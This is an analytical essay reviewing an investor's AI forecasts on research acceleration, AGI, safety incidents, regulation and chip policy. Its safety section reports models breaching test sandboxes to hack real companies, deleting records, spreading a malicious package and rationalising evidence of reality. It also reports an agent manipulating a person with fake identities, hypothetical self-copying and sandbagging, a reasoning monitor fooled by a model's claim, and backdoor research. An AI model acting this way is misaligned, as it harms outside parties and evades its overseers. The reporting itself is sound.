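METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, made the most thorough attempt. Its researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident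 that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

The estimate is less certain than "twice as fast" sounds. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify part of the conclusion.

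If the central estimate is right, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, the total was two. To reach four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at two to three times.

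Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If progress depends on the square root of each, tripling progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra arrives at roughly a tenfold speed-up in labor, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic employees informally report. If such gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation magnifies any error in METR's number. If that number were 1.1 instead of 2, the speed-up in labor would be less than one and a half times.

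OpenAI's figures mostly measure activity rather than results. By mid-August 2026, its research agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and OpenAI reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace, because the hardest work to automate becomes the bottleneck. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

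In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. Performance was very uneven. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

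Code output is an even weaker measure. Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude wrote 80 percent of its code and that output per person had risen eightfold. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits these figures with making "recursive self-improvement" a popular phrase. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modeled how such an increase would affect the speed of research. The result depends heavily on how much the rest of a researcher's job, such as deciding what to test, limits the overall pace.

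Google DeepMind's data point the other way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) put AI's share of the lab's production code at more than 75 percent but reported no significant speed-up in the lab's progress. About 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. A few weeks later, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI's help only made up for ideas getting harder to find, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely.

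Toews's November 2024 column has held up well. He told a business audience to take self-improving AI seriously when the idea sounded far-fetched, and two years later the largest labs were publishing statistics about it. But he predicted systems that "autonomously" build better ones. AI now does much of the work of building AI at all three companies, though people still choose the goals and repeatedly step in when the agents fail. Anthropic is the only one of the three where an outside evaluator has found that this is making AI improve much faster.

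### The case against "AGI"

Toews argued in March 2024 that the concept of AGI is "not particularly coherent." He considered artificial intelligence fundamentally unlike human intelligence and saw no reason to measure it by how closely it matches a person. He expected AI in 2030 to be vastly more powerful than humans in some ways and still behind them in others. He asked who would care whether a system was "general" if it could explain human biology down to the last atom.

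The uneven results at OpenAI fit this view. An agent that is good at monitoring a training run but bad at writing the code that serves a model can't be placed at a single point on a scale from subhuman to superhuman.

But this makes AGI a poor yardstick, not an incoherent concept. Toews's own definition, a system at least as good as humans "on every dimension", is clear, and no existing system meets it. It is a poor yardstick because such a system might arrive long after AI had transformed the economy. Others avoid this problem by using a less demanding definition. Aaron Rosenberg, another Radical partner, defines a narrower form of AGI as performance at the 80th percentile of humans on 80 percent of economically relevant digital tasks, in a news item that Radical printed below Toews's column on reinforcement learning. People could disagree about which tasks to include, but they could test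 whether a system meets this definition. A threshold like this matters to anyone who wants to know when AI could do most office work.

Toews predicted that the term "AGI" would fall out of wide use by 2030, though confused terms can stay popular for decades. In December 2025, he predicted that talk of AGI and superintelligence would become noticeably less common in 2026, and that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, who run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, would talk less about superintelligent AI and more about selling AI to businesses. He thought a consensus was forming that superintelligence was not imminent and might not matter much commercially.

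The prediction looks wrong, because it is hard to find the loss of interest that Toews expected. OpenAI opened its September 2026 account of its research with a sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In November, Kavukcuoglu called AGI his lab's long-term goal, while acknowledging that its definition was unsettled. However, none of this evidence comes from the four executives Toews named, and a proper test would count how often they used the words each year.

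Polling doesn't suggest that people had moved on to more mundane topics either. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll measured worry, not what people talked about, but people who had moved on would probably have answered differently.

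Toews could argue that the vocabulary has changed. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, said of recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, "I think it's their new AGI." This supports Toews's 2030 forecast, which was about the word, more than his 2026 forecast, which was also about interest in the underlying ideas. People still have that interest, since they mostly care about recursive self-improvement because they think it could lead to superintelligence.

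Toews's dislike of the term AGI is consistent with his interest in self-improving AI. A system can speed up AI research without matching humans in every respect, so someone who thinks AGI is a poor measure of progress has good reason to watch research ability instead. He was less consistent when he wrote that "true human-level AI" would remain out of reach without continual learning, because he was relying on the measure he had rejected a year earlier.

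His forecasts are harder to reconcile. In December 2025, Toews wrote that recursive self-improvement had become a central focus of AI research and that any superintelligence explosion would most likely involve it. That same month, he predicted that people would talk less about superintelligence. Both could have been right if self-improving AI had proved to be just a dull way to cut research costs, or had produced nothing. But as the labs made progress, people had more reason to ask where it would end.

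## His views on AI risk, regulation and chip policy

Toews takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously but expects the first failures to be small. He has called for a federal AI regulator, argued that US limits on chip sales to China will backfire, and warned that the whole field depends on one Taiwanese company.

### The first "real AI safety incident"

In December 2024, Toews predicted that 2025 would bring the first real AI safety incident, meaning an AI system acting on its own goals against its users' intentions. In the excerpts that Radical Ventures published, he gave two examples of what a model could do: secretly copy itself to another server to preserve itself, or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities so that people would watch it less closely. He expected people to catch the system before it did any real harm, but thought the scare would still teach everyone that AI can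 be "willful, unpredictable and deceptive".

A year later, Toews marked the prediction wrong. The closest candidate was a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to attack several organizations largely on its own. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Toews didn't count it because the hackers had set the goals and Claude had done what they wanted. He acknowledged that a real incident might have happened but gone unreported.

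In 2026, several AI companies disclosed cases in which models did harm that no user had wanted. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI was the first, disclosing on July 21 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic disclosed three cases on July 30. A week later, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company (Ortutay, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The Anthropic, Meta and Google models were doing hacking exercises that should have stayed inside a simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet.

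Anthropic later found a fourth case, and the four differ considerably in severity. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. The fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, and nobody noticed it until August.

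At first Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise.

Google reached a different conclusion about Gemini, saying that the model had caused no damage and that the behavior wasn't misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google's main evidence is that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real, which Sabin (2026) also reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. But Anthropic's research model also stopped, and it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points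 in the episode, so Gemini may have stopped only by chance.

None of these cases clearly qualifies under Toews's 2025 wording, which required the system to be "formulating and acting on its own goals", because the models were still trying to solve exercises that people had given them. His 2024 wording was looser. It described a model that hides its abilities to advance "whatever goals it has been given", so an assigned goal was enough.

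The looser definition makes more sense. The classic worry about misalignment is that a machine will pursue an assigned goal by means nobody intended, as in Nick Bostrom's famous example of an AI that turns the world into paper clips. A definition that requires the machine to invent its own goal leaves out that worry. It also puts the 2026 cases in the same category as the Chinese hacking campaign, although the hackers wanted the break-ins and the testers did not.

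Another 2026 case comes closest to what Toews described. Ortutay reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an agent had created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Toews had listed manipulating humans as a sign of a system "going rogue". The institute had given its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, but it hadn't sanctioned the agent's behavior. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

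If these cases count, Toews correctly predicted what would happen but expected it a year too early. Even the January case came after his deadline. He also underestimated the harm. Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records before anyone caught it, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in.

### How dangerous he thinks AI is

Toews treats an existential threat from AI as possible. He wrote in 2024 that humanity will have to live with AI systems that sometimes deceive people "well before" it faces such a threat.

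Marc Andreessen, a much better-known venture capitalist, rejects the threat altogether. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that an AI is a program that people build and control, that it has no wants, and that expecting it to decide to kill people is a category error. Toews also earns his living from AI companies, so a financial stake in AI doesn't determine an investor's view of the risk.

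Many researchers are more worried than Toews. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has spent years studying how a model could appear aligned in training while pursuing other goals. According to *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (Nichols, 2026), Christiano, who helped develop the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, thinks it might be hard for humanity to prevail against rogue AI.

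Andreessen and Toews disagree about whether a machine can act against people at all. The 2026 cases are evidence against Andreessen's view. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package, whether or not the model wanted anything in a philosophical sense.

Toews and the worried researchers disagree about whether the small failures will give enough warning. If those failures come first, are visible and get fixed, people can learn to control AI much as they learned to make aircraft safer. Hubinger's work gives a reason for doubt. In 2024, he and his colleagues trained models to behave badly when they saw a certain trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and one form of that training taught the models to hide it better.

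The evidence from 2026 is mixed. There were warnings before any catastrophe, as Toews expected, and companies acted on them. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time. But Anthropic reported that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring tools, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. The companies found most of the cases only later, by searching old records.

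### A federal agency for AI

Toews proposed a federal agency for AI in a June 2020 *Forbes* column, well before most investors were discussing AI regulation. He modeled the agency on the Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency.

These agencies work differently. The FDA keeps a new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. The SEC mostly makes companies disclose information to investors, and the EPA sets limits on pollution and penalizes those who exceed them. An AI agency that worked like the FDA would have the most power, since it could stop a company from releasing a model.

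In *Would Regulation Prevent AI From Becoming an Evil Overlord?*, Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, singled out Toews's proposal and argued that existing law is enough. He noted that drones already have to follow aviation rules and self-driving cars traffic laws, and that people can sue over injuries. If those laws leave a gap, lawmakers can close it. He also argued that new rules would favor large companies, which can afford to comply with them, and that other countries would keep developing AI anyway. He suggested that regulating what an AI system produces could violate its developers' right to free speech.

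The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* makes a related case against a new regulator. The federal government already has 2.1 million civilian workers and more than 430 departments, and several agencies can order recalls of unsafe products.

These arguments work best for AI that is part of a familiar product. A regulator that can recall a car with bad brakes can also recall one with bad driving software. The arguments work less well for general-purpose models. In the 2026 incidents, for example, the models were still in testing, so there was no product to recall and no reason for a traffic or aviation authority to be watching. A specialized agency could have set rules for such tests, but it would have needed staff who understood them better than the companies did.

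Straub's point about large companies is harder to answer. It also means Toews's proposal ran against his own financial interest, because he invests in start-ups, which have the most to lose from expensive rules.

The idea has since gained support in both parties. Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in *The New York Times* for an AI agency and proposed a commission to work out what it should regulate, the privacy association IAPP reported. In 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of Donald Trump's National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order to evaluate AI models roughly as the FDA evaluates drugs, according to the Blaze opinion column *It’s past time for the government to rein in AI*.

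### Trump, Musk and the states

Hassett's remark fits badly with one of Toews's forecasts. Toews predicted that Trump and Elon Musk would fall out in 2025 and that the split would "all but ensure" a hands-off federal approach to AI. Musk has long warned about the dangers of AI and supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models. Toews reasoned that with Musk gone, nobody close to Trump would push for rules.

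Musk and Trump fell out badly in June 2025, but the split probably wasn't why federal AI policy was permissive that year. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, when Musk was still one of his closest allies. If Musk couldn't or wouldn't save that order, he probably wouldn't have won new rules by staying.

As evidence for his grade, Toews wrote that Trump had just issued an order that "bans states from implementing any AI regulations at all". The order does much less. In it, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considers onerous, and asked for a bill that would override such laws, with exceptions for some, including those on child safety. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or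 a court ruling, so the state laws stayed in force.

The error doesn't change the grade, since an administration that sues states over their AI laws clearly opposes regulation. But it matters a lot to a company deciding whether it still has to obey those laws. Straub, too, had wanted state rules overridden, because a patchwork of them is expensive to follow, but he wanted Congress to do it by statute.

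### Export controls on China

In October 2022, the Biden administration banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the software and equipment needed to make them. In *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, Toews (2023) expected these controls to work. Nvidia made about 95 percent of the AI chips used in China, and he wrote that losing them would "likely be devastating to China's AI industry".

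By December 2025, Toews expected the chip export controls to "backfire spectacularly". He still called them a bold decision with a clear logic, but he thought they traded a short-term gain for a long-term loss. In his view, being cut off had convinced China's leaders that they needed their own AI chips, and China has the engineers, money and determination to develop them. He predicted that China would make "concrete, meaningful progress" in 2026, though its chips would not come close to Nvidia's best, and that Nvidia would eventually lose its global dominance.

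The two positions are compatible, since a ban can hurt at first and backfire later. But the first forecast, that China's industry would be devastated, already looked wrong by the time he made the second. That same month, while grading his 2025 list, Toews described the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as superior to Meta's Llama 4.

Supporters of the controls say the early ones failed because they were too weak. DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model on chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay just within the 2022 limits, and the United States didn't close that loophole until 2023.

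Supporters of the controls also dispute that these prompted China to build its own chip industry. Beijing set up a large national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. If China was always going to build its own industry, the controls did the United States little long-term harm and slowed a rival in the meantime. Toews could answer that these plans didn't guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. As long as Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, they had little reason to accept worse ones from Huawei, and the ban gave Huawei customers.

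Some evidence supports Toews's answer. When the US government let Nvidia resume selling a weaker chip to China in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

The short term matters more if AI is advancing quickly. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, argued in a January 2025 essay that the next few years could decide which countries lead in AI, and that limiting China's supply of chips could be decisive. This is awkward for Toews, who also takes self-improving AI seriously. If AI may soon speed up its own development, a lead of a few years could matter far more than Nvidia's market share in the 2030s. His argument is stronger if progress is gradual and the chip industry has decades to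 adjust.

Any Chinese progress in 2026 is an imperfect test of the export rules Toews criticized, because it has happened under looser ones. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200. Toews's later writing suggests that China remains well behind. In mid-2026, he wrote that the world's supply of AI chips was still limited by how many machines one Dutch company, ASML, could build and by TSMC's factory capacity. China has never had access to ASML's most advanced machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. This fits his prediction that China would not come close to parity in 2026, but it is also the best evidence that controls on equipment work.

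Toews will probably be able to mark the prediction right, since "significant strides" is a low bar for a country spending so heavily. Even then, the controls would have backfired only if China ended up with a stronger chip industry than it would have had without them, and nobody can observe that directly.

### Dependence on Taiwan

Toews's 2023 essay was mostly about the danger that a war over Taiwan would pose to AI. TSMC made all of the world's advanced AI chips, whoever designed them, and its main factories are on Taiwan's west coast, about 110 miles from mainland China. This left the field of AI with a "single point of failure". He repeated the warning in a talk at a TED conference on AI in San Francisco, and Radical Ventures shared the talk with its readers.

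Toews didn't rely on Taiwan's "silicon shield", which some people find reassuring. According to this theory, China won't attack because it needs TSMC too, and the United States will defend the island for the same reason. But China's claim to Taiwan dates to 1949 and has little to do with chips. The export controls also weaken the shield somewhat, because China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's factories if it can't buy their best chips.

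Toews didn't think China could capture TSMC's factories in Taiwan and run them. The factories need a constant flow of parts, materials and expertise from foreign suppliers, who would stop cooperating, and Taiwan or the United States might destroy the factories first. Everyone would then have to do without TSMC's chips. Samsung was the nearest substitute, but when it began making its most advanced chips in 2022, only 10 to 20 percent of them worked, compared with as much as 80 percent at TSMC. Toews thought Samsung would need years to catch up. In the meantime, AI companies could keep using the chips already in data centers, along with older designs made elsewhere. Prices would soar, and start-ups would suffer more than Google or OpenAI.

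TSMC was building two factories in Arizona, but Toews didn't expect them to solve the problem. They would produce about 600,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year, less than 5 percent of the company's total of more than 13 million. That figure somewhat understates Arizona's importance to AI, which depends on advanced chips. Most of the 13 million wafers are for older and simpler chips, so Arizona's share of advanced chips is larger. TSMC has since raised its planned investment in the state from $40 billion to $165 billion, and it began making Nvidia's AI chips there in 2025.

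Toews's warning has held up better than some of the invasion forecasts he cited. He wrote that many policymakers in Washington expected an invasion of Taiwan by 2027 or even 2025, and 2025 passed without one. Three years after the essay, he was still describing the same bottleneck.

Toews has changed his view of how permanent TSMC's dominance is. In 2023 he called its position "unassailable" and cited GlobalFoundries, a rival backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, which spent billions trying to keep up and gave up in 2018. In 2026 he forecast that TSMC's dominance would end by 2030, comparing TSMC and ASML to Xerox, IBM and AT&T, which had also once seemed invincible. Demand for AI chips has grown enormously, so a challenger now has much more to win. But the difficulties that defeated GlobalFoundries remain, and it takes about four years, the full span of his forecast, to plan, build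 and fill a single advanced factory.

### Elections, jobs and rights for AIs

Toews predicted in a headline that AI would be one of the central issues in the 2026 midterm elections, and in the text below it he wrote that AI would dominate them. He expected job losses to divide both parties. Trump would feel pressure to protect workers from a technology he had championed. Democrats would want to slow AI down without looking hostile to innovation, and to fight climate change while data centers needed more power. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, called for federal control of AI, which is a small sign that AI did complicate politics on the right. Showing that AI dominated the elections would take much stronger evidence, such as surveys in which voters ranked it close to the economy in importance.

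Toews cited an MIT study as evidence that job loss was already under way, writing that AI can now replace 11.7 percent of the US workforce. The researchers estimated that 11.7 percent of wages are paid for work that AI is technically able to do. They did not predict that those jobs would disappear, since an employer may find it too expensive or too risky to give the work to AI, or may use the time saved for something else.

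In a bolder, longer-range forecast, Toews expected job loss to be a leading political issue by 2030 and ideas like universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to go from "fringe theories to adopted legislation". The job loss prediction looks likely, but the one about basic income is much harder to fulfill because a national program would cost trillions of dollars a year. A small local program might still satisfy his wording.

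Toews forecasts that a debate over legal rights for AIs will reach courtrooms and the campaign trail in 2030, though he doesn't expect such rights to be widespread by then. He expects users to grow attached to AIs with convincing personalities, and humanoid robots to make AIs seem more like people than objects. That could start a political debate even if no AI is conscious. Utah and Idaho have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Bengio opposes granting AIs rights because people may need to shut down a dangerous system, which would be harder if it had a legal right to keep running.
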